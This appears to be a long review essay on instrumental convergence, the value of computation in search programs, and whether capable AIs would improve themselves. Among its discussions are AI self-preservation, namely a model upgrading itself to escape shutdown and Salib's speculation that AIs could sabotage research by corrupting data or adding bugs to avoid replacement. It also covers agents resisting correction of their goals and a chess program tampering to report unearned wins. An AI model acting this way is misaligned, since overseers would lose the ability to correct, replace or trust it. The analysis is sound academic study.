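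Sixteen simulations cost 0.08, just under the 0.083 that perfect information was worth. The agent goes beyond sixteen only if eight pairs in a row end level, which has probability (4/9)⁸, or about one in 660. It then runs at least 18 simulations, at a total cost of at least 0.09, to make a decision that perfect information could have improved by at most 0.083.

The agent hasn't made a mistake, though. At the tie after sixteen simulations, it has lost the 0.08 whatever it does next. Its beliefs are the same as at the start, so another attempt has the same expected net gain of 0.032, and it is right to continue. This is true whenever the results are level, so a run could in principle go on for ever, although the probability of that is zero. On average the agent runs 3.6 simulations, well within the bound of 16.7.

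This makes it hard to tell from a single case whether an agent thinks too much. Someone who watched one of these long runs might conclude that the agent enjoyed thinking or was irrational. They would have to watch it make many decisions to find out whether either was true.

### Choosing what to think about

The agent also has to decide which computation to run, and the best choice can depend on options that the computation gives no information about. Hay and colleagues describe an agent with three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent already knows what the third is worth. The agent can find out what either uncertain option is worth, but each time it does so, its payoff falls by 0.2.

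If the known option is worth 0, the agent does best to investigate the riskier option first, which gives it an expected 1.05 after costs. Starting with the safer option gives it 1.01, and choosing without investigating gives it 1. If the known option is worth 1, the agent does better to start with the safer option, which gives it an expected 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with the riskier one. The order reverses even though the investigations are the same, because a poor result for the safer option does less harm when the agent can fall back on a known option worth 1.

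So a goal makes only particular computations valuable, and only in particular circumstances. Choosing the most informative computation can also be a poor strategy. *Search as Computation Allocation* constructs problems in which that computation has an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one. For instance, an agent could learn a great deal about which of two nearly identical options is better, but gain almost nothing by choosing correctly.

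### Results in Othello and Go

Board games are a good test of these ideas because they have far more positions than a program has time to examine. The usual method when Russell and Wefald were working was alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips only positions that can't affect the result. Their Othello program, MGSS*, estimated how much analysing each position would improve its choice of move, analysed the most valuable one, and moved when nothing further was worth analysing. It could therefore skip positions that might have mattered but probably wouldn't. Russell and Wefald reported that MGSS* examined significantly fewer positions than an alpha-beta program that judged them in the same way, and soundly beat it. They also called the single-step assumption behind MGSS* "untenable in general".

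Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, reported results for an improved version that could evaluate the replies to a move one at a time and stop partway. Against an alpha-beta program that looked two moves ahead, it won eight games and lost eight, examining 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against one that looked six moves ahead, it won six and lost two, examining 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323.

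Eight games are too few to show that the program was the stronger player, since an equally strong player would win at least six of eight about one time in seven. Russell called the results preliminary, and he had adjusted the program's cost of time for each opponent until it played at least as well. Still, the program played competitively while examining about a sixtieth as many positions, which is impressive.

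Examining fewer positions doesn't necessarily mean less computing, though. In *Rational partial state-graph search*, Frank noted that the original MGSS* had to do extra calculations to decide what to examine, so its running time grew faster than the number of positions it examined. Frank also traced a weakness of the program to the single-step assumption, which made it stop searching once no single position could change its move. The same fault makes an agent stop after one simulation in A-or-B.

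Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a leading Go program of the time, and played their version against the original on a small 9×9 board. The original chose its simulations by a rule designed for choosing among slot machines. The modified version kept that rule for positions deeper in the game, but used an estimate of the value of computation to decide which of its possible moves to simulate. If it estimated that no simulation was worth more than a fixed amount c, it made its move and saved the unused simulations for later moves.

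They played 1,000 games at each setting. The modified program did best with a nominal 10,000 simulations per move and c set at one millionth, winning 64% of its games. Its advantage was greatest with a medium number of simulations. With too few, it stopped early and chose bad moves, and with a great many, the simulations it saved helped little later.

A 64% share of 1,000 games is far more than luck would explain. But Hay and colleagues chose their value of c by trying several in matches like these, which probably inflates the result a little, and Pachi had stronger engines than the one they played against. The two programs also differed in which simulations they ran as well as when they stopped, so the 64% doesn't measure how much the stopping rule contributed. Hay and colleagues do say that stopping early and saving simulations substantially improved their program. In a later thesis, *Principles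 of Metalevel Control*, Hay trained programs for the board game Hex to choose their own computations, and these programs beat the slot-machine rule when the number of computations was small. In both games, choosing computations carefully helped less when the program could do many of them.

### If computation becomes very cheap

On this view, a goal gives an agent a reason to think up to a limit, which rises as computation takes fewer resources or the stakes increase. The limit can be very high. Perfect information would be enormously valuable to Bostrom's potential first superintelligence, and the mathematics allows such an agent to think on a vast scale. The limit is also consistent with Omohundro's resource balance principle, under which an agent stops thinking about a question when it has a better use for the resources, though the two views disagree about how soon that happens.

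People who expect instrumental convergence can reply that the point where thinking stops being worthwhile will come later and later, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If c were a millionth in A-or-B, the ceiling would be almost 250,000 simulations. They can add that a calculation for one decision underestimates the value of thinking, because an agent can often reuse the results. Hay and colleagues acknowledge this for Go, where a simulation run for one move can still be useful several moves later, and they would need to extend their theory to account for it fully. Omohundro's lasting improvements, such as faster algorithms, are the extreme case of reuse. If computation cost nothing, there would be no limit on worthwhile thinking, as with the machine that endlessly checks its 32 paperclips.

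The cost of a computation includes whatever else the agent could have done with the same resources, which economists call its opportunity cost. In the Go program, for example, c estimated what one more simulation would be worth on a later move, not the electricity or clock time it would use. Because simulations could be saved for later moves, the program sometimes did better to move immediately, even when it had simulations left.

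Suppose an agent has 100 decisions like A-or-B to make and a machine that can run 1,000 simulations in the time available. The agent gives each decision ten simulations. Electricity is free, but running two extra simulations for one decision takes two away from another, where each would have added about 0.0009. The agent should therefore reason as if c were about 0.0009 and stop early on any decision for which a further simulation is worth less than that.

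If the machine were ten times as fast and the agent still had only 100 decisions, it could give each of them 100 simulations, and the opportunity cost would fall to about 0.00001. If it also had ten times as many decisions, the opportunity cost would still be 0.0009. So opportunity cost limits thinking only if the agent finds new uses for computation as fast as it gets more. An agent with many projects probably would, but one with a single small task and an otherwise idle machine would not. Only other drawbacks, such as delay or the chance that its checking does some damage, could stop that agent from thinking more.

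The limit on thinking also applies only to an agent that can accept some risk of choosing badly. *Search as Computation Allocation* distinguishes agents that weigh the quality of a decision against the computation it takes from agents that must prove their answer correct before they stop. Some search programs are of the second type. They are designed to reach a proof with as little work as possible, but they don't stop until they have one, however much work that takes.

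Opportunity cost limits how long an agent should think about any one question. If the only other use for its machine is thinking about other questions, the machine never stops running, and the agent moves from one question to the next. A high opportunity cost is even a reason to acquire more computing power. The agent with 100 decisions and 1,000 simulations would gain about 0.0009 from each of the next few simulations, so it should buy them if the price of each is below that in the units of its goal.

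## The case that a capable agent would decline to improve itself

An agent that rents more processor time has the same goal afterwards. One that changes the way it thinks might not, and its better thinking would then serve some other goal. Salib, a law professor who made this argument in 2024, accepts that self-improvement may be technically possible and even easy. He thinks that most AIs able to do it would have good reason not to, because an improved system threatens the original in the same way that AI more capable than people threatens people. (He says that an AI "fears" its successor, but only as a metaphor.)

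Salib takes his premises from people who worry about AI. Capability and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost anything. Whatever its goal, it has reason to gather resources and protect itself. It is also hard to ensure that such a system has the goals its maker intended (the alignment problem). These premises apply whether the maker is a person or a machine.

### Successors, shared objectives and edited selves

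Salib begins with a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts to dismantle the hardware that the paperclip AI runs on. When the paperclip AI tries to disable the steel collector, the steel collector destroys it.

The paperclip AI might do better to give the new system its own goal, though the two could still become rivals. Designers train many AI systems with an objective function, a formula that scores what the system does. An AI could copy this formula exactly, which nobody can do with human values. But if the formula counts only the paperclips that the AI makes itself, the copy will count only those that the new system makes, and the two will compete for the same wire. Salib expects most goals to refer to the agent in this way, since a system would learn very little from a formula that rewarded it for every paperclip made anywhere in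 the world.

The paperclip AI could avoid the rivalry by tying both systems to a single objective function, so that a gain for one is a gain for the other. It could do this by running two programs side by side or by retraining itself until it became the successor. Salib thinks neither method would be enough, because a trained system may not care about its objective function. Through what researchers call goal misgeneralization, it may have learned to value something that merely went along with high scores in training. If training rewarded the AI for bending wire into clips, it might have come to value the bending. If it then retrained itself under the same formula, it might find that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The improved version would make more paperclips, but the original would consider it a disaster because it valued bending wire.

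Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed one key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so every key the AI picked up could earn it a reward. When the researchers put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib also gives humans as an example. Natural selection favoured those who left more descendants, but people came to value food and sex for their own sake, and learning about evolution hasn't changed that.

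He gives three reasons to expect this in most highly capable systems. First, many goals correlate with the intended one during training, and training reinforces whichever one the system happens on first. Second, some of these goals are easier to plan around. For example, it is simpler to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about breakfast than about one's number of descendants. Third, developers tend to discard systems that pursue the score directly, because those systems find ways to cheat. These are good reasons to expect some misgeneralization, but an AI can't work out from them how likely it is in a successor that it has trained carefully.

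Editing its own code would not obviously help the AI either. Its learned goals are spread over billions of numerical parameters that nobody can yet interpret, so it can't find the part that makes it value bending wire and leave it unchanged. If the edit did change its goal, the edited version would not want to change it back.

### How sure the agent has to be

Salib concludes that the paperclip AI had better not create its successor without a guarantee. But an agent that tries to achieve its goal as well as it can needs only good enough odds.

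Call an upgrade faithful if the improved system still pursues the original's goal. Let v be what the agent expects without the upgrade, f what it would expect after a faithful one, and u what it would expect after an unfaithful one, all measured by its present goal. If p is the chance that the upgrade is faithful, the agent should upgrade when pf + (1 − p)u is greater than v, or

p > (v − u)/(f − u).

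Suppose the agent expects a value of 60 without an upgrade, 80 after a faithful one and 0 after an unfaithful one. It should upgrade only if the upgrade is more than 75% likely to be faithful. If it expects only 10 without the upgrade, perhaps because its owners are about to shut it down, the threshold is 12.5%. An unfaithful successor could also still produce some value for the agent. If that value is 40, the threshold for the agent that expects 60 falls from 75% to 50%.

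The threshold is high for an agent that is already doing nearly as well as it could. It is 97.5% for an agent that expects 78 out of a possible 80, but only 6% for one that expects 60 and could expect 1,000. Salib's argument therefore works best for agents with modest goals, and much less well for Bostrom's potential first superintelligence, whose goals are fairly unbounded.

The agent can also investigate before it decides. Suppose it is 70% sure that the upgrade would be faithful. Upgrading untested would be worth 56, so it would stay as it is, at 60. Now suppose it can test the successor before handing over control, with a test that catches 90% of unfaithful successors and never rejects a faithful one. If it upgrades only after a pass, it can expect

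0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 60 = 72.2,

so the test is worth 12.2 before costs. A test that caught only 20% of unfaithful successors would be worthless, because even after a pass the agent would do better not to upgrade. This matters if an unfaithful successor can behave well until it is in control.

### An economic model of the same fear

The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), which he published in *AI & Society* in 2026. In his "jungle economy", a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. An AI that makes paperclips starts with no power but can spend resources to gain some. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses up, the AI will keep gaining power until it has taken everything.

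Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in gaining power. The specialist would put all its resources into becoming more powerful, including those it took from the paperclip AI, which would be too weak to stop it. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, whereas without the specialist it would make some, so it never switches the specialist on. The paperclip AI therefore gets resources only by voluntary trade, and people are no worse off than if it didn't exist.

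The paperclip AI does switch on research AIs, which look for better ways to turn resources into paperclips. They accumulate no power, so it can always withhold resources from them. A research AI therefore can't do it much harm, whereas the power specialist is certain to be unfaithful and would leave the paperclip AI with nothing. Gans's agent wants to improve its thinking as long as no other agent ends up in charge.

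Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could design a specialist that gathers power and hands it over. He argues that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished, so it would have reason to avoid being switched off and to keep gathering power in case its maker needed more. But his result depends on the assumption that self-improvement requires a separate agent, which Salib considers contestable. If a single AI could improve itself and hold its later self to its original goal, it would again take everything. Gans says his paper can't settle whether that is possible. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, he concluded that the greater risk was a person building an AI to seek power.

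### Keeping a goal through self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that modifies itself. At every step, the agent chooses both an action and how it will decide at the next step. It can change how it decides by adopting a new policy, a complete rule for what to do in any situation, or a new utility function, which represents its goal.

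Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves and finds a bug that lets it type a command to change its own goal. It could give itself a goal that every outcome satisfies perfectly. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the goal it would have by then, so typing the command is its best move. An "ignorant" agent predicts the future as if nothing it did could change its policy, so it is indifferent to the command and might type it, or damage its own circuits, by accident. A "realistic" agent foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its present goal. It doesn't type the command, because a version of itself that was satisfied with every result would win fewer games.

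Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every later version of it will choose as well as the original would have, by the original's standards. This supports Omohundro's view that a rational agent protects its goal, but only for realistic agents. Such an agent would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a mistake in its goal. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so the agent might still tamper with the chess program to report wins it hadn't earned.

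The theorem doesn't show whether an agent should upgrade, because it assumes an agent that plans perfectly and knows exactly what each modification would do. That agent has nothing to gain from better thinking and no doubt about its successor's goal. Salib's AI could gain from better thinking, but it is unsure what goal its successor would have.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the result breaks down if the agent plans slightly less than perfectly. They assume that it can gain at most 1 unit of utility per step and values each step's utility at γ times that of the step before. If γ is 0.99, it can get at most 100 in total. Suppose its choices at the start are within ε = 0.1 of the best possible. It gives little weight to a flaw that will appear only at a distant step t, so it may accept a modification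 that leads to a loss, measured at that step, of up to

ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

The loss is 1 after about 230 steps, 10 after about 460, and the whole 100 after about 690. If the agent couldn't modify itself, the loss would stay at or below 0.1.

Self-modification doesn't increase the possible loss from errors of knowledge alone. An agent that plans perfectly, but with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong goal, never adopts a version that it would consider worse, and its possible loss doesn't grow over time. The loss can still be large. For example, Tětek and colleagues' formula allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100 if the agent's probabilities are wrong by up to one percentage point at each step.

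These are worst cases, for an agent that can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly, but they show that a nearly rational agent may accept changes that ruin its performance later. They also ask whether an agent that could reason explicitly about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, and Salib's argument implies that it would.

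### Trusting a more capable reasoner

An agent might refuse every change that it couldn't prove safe. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) showed that, in one model based on formal logic, simple approaches to this fail in one of two ways.

One reason an agent might decline to improve itself is the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rules of proof but finds proofs faster. To approve the successor in advance, the agent has to know that whatever the successor proves will be true. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent system of the relevant kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent would have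 to check each of the successor's conclusions itself, which defeats the purpose of a faster successor. The agent therefore can't justify even some obviously safe rewrites.

If the agent simply trusts its later versions, it can fall into the procrastination paradox. Suppose it has to press a button, but any day will do. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or make sure that a later one does, so it needn't press it today. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

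People sometimes trust systems whose choices they can't predict. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could reason as reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

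The Löbian obstacle is a serious problem for an agent that insists on proof, but it doesn't stop one that would upgrade at 75% confidence. Proof may also be possible for some changes. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that every modification a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even as it changes. This would suit a change to a sorting routine, but it would be much harder to apply to a learned goal, because someone would first have to state what the goal is.

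### Which ability comes first

Salib argues that whether a particular AI would decline to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the improved version with its own goals. An AI that can improve itself before it sees the risk will start at once and stop only when it notices the risk. One that sees the risk first will not start until it has solved alignment, and one that already knows how to align the improved version has no reason to wait.

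Salib thinks that AIs will probably recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then become able to improve themselves, and solve alignment last. To recognize the risk, an AI needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that same understanding and a command of advanced machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because most ways of building a more capable system don't produce an aligned one. People seem to have found these problems difficult in the same order. Most can grasp the danger (Salib cites *Terminator 2*), few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain why an AI might have reason to fear a more capable one, but it didn't seem very good at machine-learning research.

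Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs are roughly as capable as people, "at least if AIs have their way", because they would be clever enough to see the danger but not to remove it. People would then have a chance to solve alignment first. He adds that it would also be good news if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, since people can already improve AI and so would probably solve alignment soon. But this would help only if people solved it before the AIs did. An AI that didn't share people's goals would be no safer for them if it could align its successors with its own.

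The argument is weakest where it moves from seeing the risk to declining the upgrade. An AI can understand that its successor might be unfaithful and still find the odds acceptable. AI developers understand the arguments about risk and carry on, which Salib attributes partly to competition. GPT-4's explanations are even weaker evidence that an AI would decline, because a model that can set out an argument on request may not act on it. The prediction is also hard to test, because if progress continued past human level, people might be driving it, or the AIs might be unable to refuse.

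### Faster hardware, simple goals, rivals and developers

An agent could improve itself in many ways that don't seem to affect its goals, such as running on faster processors, consulting a better search engine, or using narrow programs for particular jobs. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but replies that getting it might require something as conspicuous as building a semiconductor factory, which people could notice and stop. Much greater speed might also change the agent's priorities. A simulated human brain running thousands of times faster than normal would find the physical world painfully slow, and might come to want different things from the person it was copied from.

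The reply is plausible for enormous increases in speed, but an agent could rent processors instead of building a factory, and could check its behaviour after each small increase. Salib's argument is stronger if it covers only improvements that might change the agent's goals, but an agent could decline all of those and still become much more capable.

Another objection is that simple goals are easier to copy. An AI that wanted only paperclips might be confident of passing its goal on, while one with something like human values would risk losing more of them in copying. The AIs restrained by caution would then be the ones people have least reason to fear. Salib's account of misgeneralization partly answers this, since a simple objective function can produce a system whose learned goals are complex and hard to locate. That answer doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is written in its code, like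 the chess player that Everitt and colleagues describe.

An AI could also make exact copies of itself, which would have the same learned goals without retraining. Salib answers that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members want. The copies would also compete with one another if each copy's goals referred to itself. The original could reduce both dangers by making a few copies for a single task and deleting them afterwards, provided they didn't resist.

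Rivals make it harder for an agent to decline. Suppose an agent gives its upgrade a 50% chance of being faithful, so that upgrading is worth 40. Declining is worth 60 if its rivals also decline, but only 10 if one of them upgrades. The agent should upgrade if it thinks the chance of a rival doing so is above 40%. Two such agents could both decline indefinitely, or both upgrade because each expects the other to.

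Salib thinks that AIs might manage this better than people have, because there may be only a few of them at first, they might show one another their code, and an exact copy could predict what its twin would do. But he says that the goals of trained systems are hidden in parameters nobody can interpret, and acknowledges in a footnote that this could make the code hard for another AI to read. If an AI can't tell what its own successor would want, it will probably struggle to verify a rival's intentions.

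Finally, developers may improve AI whatever the AIs prefer. Salib concedes this, and speculates that AIs might respond by sabotaging research, such as by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. They would have a reason to do so, because developers tend to stop running a model once they have a better one. But a model that can't prevent its replacement has less to lose by upgrading itself. If it expects a value of 10 when its developers replace it, a 12.5% chance of a faithful successor is enough to justify the upgrade.

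## The case that a goal alone does not produce the drive

In Salib's argument, an AI knows it could become more capable but declines to improve itself because the improved version might want something else. Some philosophers question an earlier step, arguing that merely having a goal doesn't give an agent a reason to gather resources or improve its mind. Even if an agent has such a reason, research on programs that choose their own computations suggests that it might not recognize the reason or be able to work out how strong it is.

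### More than what?

Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella if doing so promotes that goal, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. Almost all philosophers accept this link between reasons and promotion. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis then depends on what "promote" means. Sharadin mostly discusses reasons to acquire extreme amounts of resources, but says the argument should also apply to reasons to think.

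Sharadin argues that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Saying that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely leaves open what the act should be compared with. Sharadin imagines Artie, who wants a job at Princeton. Artie will get it if he writes to the head of department or to the dean, and lose it if he writes to the president. If he didn't write to the head of department, he would write to the dean. So writing to the head of department makes success no more likely than not doing so, even though it guarantees him the job. Comparing an act with doing nothing, or with the moment before the act, fails in other cases. On Sharadin's view, Artie promotes his goal by writing to the head of department rather than the president, but not by writing to the head of department rather than the dean.

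Sharadin thinks the worrying claim, that almost any goal favours acquiring extreme resources over moderate ones, is false. Almost any goal does favour extreme resources over none, but an agent will rarely have only those two options. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, he is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. If he wanted to be middle class, a fortune would prevent that.

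Claims about thinking are incomplete in the same way. Suppose the shop closes in ten minutes and he isn't sure which street it is on. Thinking for a minute rather than setting off at random might raise his chance of getting the gum from 50% to 90%. Thinking for ten minutes rather than one would reduce that chance to zero. The value of computation avoids this problem because it always compares computing with stopping. In the A-or-B example, running one simulation rather than none improves the choice by 1/12, but running two rather than one adds nothing.

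Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more closely match what the goal describes. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes its goal with each grain it counts, but not by acquiring resources or working out a faster way to count. On this account, hardly any goal would favour more thinking. But a traveller clearly has a reason to buy a train ticket, even though buying it brings her no nearer her destination. Sharadin notes that supporters usually combine this account with the one about probability, and they then have to specify the baseline against which the act makes success more likely.

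The best reply to Sharadin is that a dollar doesn't guarantee the gum. The shop might have raised its prices or run out, and a richer customer could go elsewhere. Extra resources would then help slightly, as extra tests help Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. They would help much more with an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended, and that having resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily own many millions of dollars, but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing a lot of resources also carries risks that a more modest agent avoids. A machine that tried to seize a data centre might calculate more digits, but its owners might switch it off instead.

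That answer makes convergence depend on the cost and risk of getting more computing power, which the fifth premise of the argument for self-improvement also concerns. It works well for an agent that would have to fight for computing power, but much less well for one that could rent it cheaply or already has an idle machine. Sharadin thinks any remaining reasons are probably very weak, but even a weak reason can be decisive if nothing counts against it.

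### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis. If an intelligent agent could want anything, someone who knows nothing about its design might treat its desires as a random draw. Gallow calls the agent Sia and asks which choices she would probably make. Like Sharadin, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. For example, being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one.

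In Gallow's model, D(W) measures how well a possible world W would satisfy Sia's desires. Each world's number is independent of the others. All the numbers have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above it as the same amount below. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if she performs A.

Random desires are then exactly as likely to favour A over B as B over A, whatever the two acts are. Any desires that favour A can be turned into equally probable desires that favour B by reflecting the number assigned to each world about the average, so that a world 3 above it moves to 3 below. So if Sia had to choose between improving her mind and dancing the Macarena, nobody could predict which she would prefer.

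With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some acts than others. The expected utility of an act with one certain outcome is a single random number, while that of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many such numbers, which tends to be less extreme. Predictable acts are therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ P_A(W)²), which is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for two equally likely outcomes and 0.5 for four. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29% chance of choosing the least. He thinks that enhancing her mind may leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. That would make her slightly less likely to do it.

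Gallow does find a tendency to keep options open. Suppose Sia is offered five different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she has a four in five chance of waiting. She also tends to preserve her present desires, as Salib assumes. But keeping her options open needn't protect her life. If she could either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and faced the same choice each time she survived, with random desires she would often choose to play.

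Pausing to think also keeps options open, provided they don't expire, but Sia could keep them open equally well by waiting without thinking. Like the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, she also works out the best act without effort, so little follows directly from her case about how much she should think.

Suppose Sia has two unlabelled buttons that deliver different prizes, and she can work out which is which before she presses one. If she cares only about the prize, she does better by thinking first, whichever prize she prefers, because she then gets it every time instead of half the time. Leaving aside the time and effort it takes, thinking is worth half the difference between how much she values the two prizes.

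Gallow would object that Sia might also care about the thinking itself. Suppose there are four outcomes, x or y with or without thinking, and each has an independent random value from the same normal distribution. The plans "think, then take x" and "think, then take y" each beat pressing blindly exactly half the time, as Gallow's result requires. But Sia thinks first if either plan beats pressing blindly, which happens about 70% of the time. Any two plans can therefore be equally likely to beat each other even though the best plan usually starts with thinking.

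It is also unrealistic to assume that each world's value is independent of the others'. Under that assumption, if Sia would love to win a prize after thinking, she is no more likely than anyone else to want the same prize without thinking. Most recognizable goals assign similar values to similar outcomes. As the values of winning with and without thinking get closer, the share of goals that favour thinking before choosing rises from 70% towards 100%, though the share would be lower if thinking used up time or other resources. Gallow's argument is therefore stronger against redesigning one's mind, which has unpredictable results, than against thinking about the decision at hand.

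### What an agent has to know about itself

Sia at least knows that thinking first is one of her options. A simple chess program may represent nothing except positions and legal moves. It has a goal, and a faster processor would help it win, but none of the moves it evaluates would get it a faster processor.

To seek computing power, an agent has to represent itself as a reasoner whose success depends on computation. It needs to know that it can get more computation and that having more would lead it to make different, better choices. Everitt and colleagues' "ignorant" agent would not meet these conditions, because it assumes that nothing it does can change how it decides.

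An agent that followed textbook decision theory exactly would fail too. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman quotes Leonard Savage's 1967 complaint that the theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. The theory requires this because it assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. An agent that saw itself this way would expect to learn nothing by calculating, so it would value every calculation at minus its cost.

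Lipman avoids this by letting the agent be uncertain about facts that logic already settles. The agent treats the digit as if it depended on the state of the world, and when it calculates, it rules out states that were never logically possible. An agent needs some way like this to represent what it hasn't worked out before it can see any value in calculating.

### Deciding how to decide

Even an agent that sees the value of thinking has to decide how much to do, and that decision also takes thought. In Lipman's example, an agent gets $100 if it picks 0. If it picks 1, it gets nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can read the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Suppose it considers both possibilities equally likely. Each choice is then worth $100, while knowing the answer would let it expect

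1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 200 = 150.

So the agent should test the number if the test costs less than $50. But it may not know how long the test would take, or whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. It could buy a book of algorithms to find out, without knowing whether the book is worth buying. Each way of resolving its uncertainty is a new option that it can also be uncertain about.

This regress is a problem for any theory on which people choose imperfect actions because finding better ones would take too much thought. Such theories often assume that people choose the best procedure for deciding, but choosing that procedure could also take too much thought.

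Lipman shows that the idea is at least consistent. For a set of actions A, Φ(A) is the same set with every way of investigating those actions added. Φ(Φ(A)) then adds ways of investigating the investigations, and so on. The regress ends if some set O satisfies O = Φ(O), meaning that O already contains every way of investigating its own members. An ordinary infinite sequence doesn't generally reach such a set. For example, a procedure might use one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on forever. No finite level contains that procedure, but it becomes possible when all the levels are combined. Lipman proves that a "transfinite" sequence, which continues after infinitely many levels, reaches such a set if there is a limit on how much one computation can reveal.

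The agent then picks whichever option in that set looks best to it. It doesn't have to work through the levels, because the sequence is only the economist's way of constructing the model. But the agent may be badly mistaken about its options, and the theorem doesn't show how to estimate what a computation is worth.

In practice, an agent has to divide its time between planning how to reason and reasoning. Horvitz took up this problem with co-authors in a paper by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. A formula from *Learning to select computations* shows what is at stake. If an agent has T hours, and needs t₁ hours to select each simulation and t₂ to run it, it can complete

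T / (t₁ + t₂)

simulations, rounded down. In 24 hours, it could run 96 simulations of 15 minutes each if it selected them instantly. If it also needed 15 minutes to select each one, it could run only 48, and these would have to be as useful together as 96 that it hadn't selected carefully. The agent could spend time on deciding how to divide the 24 hours too.

### Why the best choice of computations is out of reach

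The best rule for A-or-B takes only a short calculation, but Lin and colleagues considered problems in which the world changes while the agent thinks, such as a Mars rover planning what to do as a sandstorm approaches. Each state in their model combines the rover's situation with the exact internal state of its planning program. At each step, the rover either acts on its current plan or lets the program run a little longer while the storm gets closer.

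Lin and colleagues prove that solving this combined problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program to the end, so the time required grows no faster than a fixed power of the planner's running time. Computer scientists usually regard such problems as tractable, but Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", partly because it takes appreciably longer than making the plan. With 1,000 possible situations and a planner that passes through a million internal states, there could be a billion combinations to consider. The rover then has to decide how much time to spend on metareasoning, which starts the regress.

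The rover may also have to run its planner to the end to find out which internal states it would pass through, and by then it would have the finished plan. The proof assumes the rover knows in advance how its planner will progress. If it doesn't, it has to learn this from experience, which makes the problem even harder.

The number of possibilities can also be enormous in a world that doesn't change. In one test in *Learning to select computations*, an agent plans a route through a branching tree and can give up some reward to reveal whether any point is worth +1 or −1. A tree of height 3 has 15 points, each known to be good, known to be bad or unexamined, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible states of knowledge. A tree of height 4 has 31 points and about 600 trillion states. The researchers calculated the best rule for heights 2 and 3 but didn't try larger trees because the calculation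 would have taken much longer than six hours.

Even an agent that wants to achieve its goal and understands that thinking would help generally can't calculate the exact value of thinking. It needs a shortcut, which has to come from somewhere other than the goal.

### Leaving the valuation to the designer

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian asked which program would do best on a given machine in a given environment, taking into account the time it uses. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run has higher expected utility. Whoever chooses the program can account for thinking time in advance, so the program itself doesn't have to.

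Suppose a designer is choosing among three programs for A-or-B, with c at 0.01. The first runs one simulation and acts, for an expected value of 0.573 after subtracting c for each simulation. The second looks up the ideal stopping rule in a stored table and gets 0.577. The third, which reasons most explicitly about the value of computation, works out the same rule afresh each time. This uses as much computation as five simulations, so it gets 0.527, the lowest of the three. The designer should install the program with the table, or the first one if the table doesn't fit in memory.

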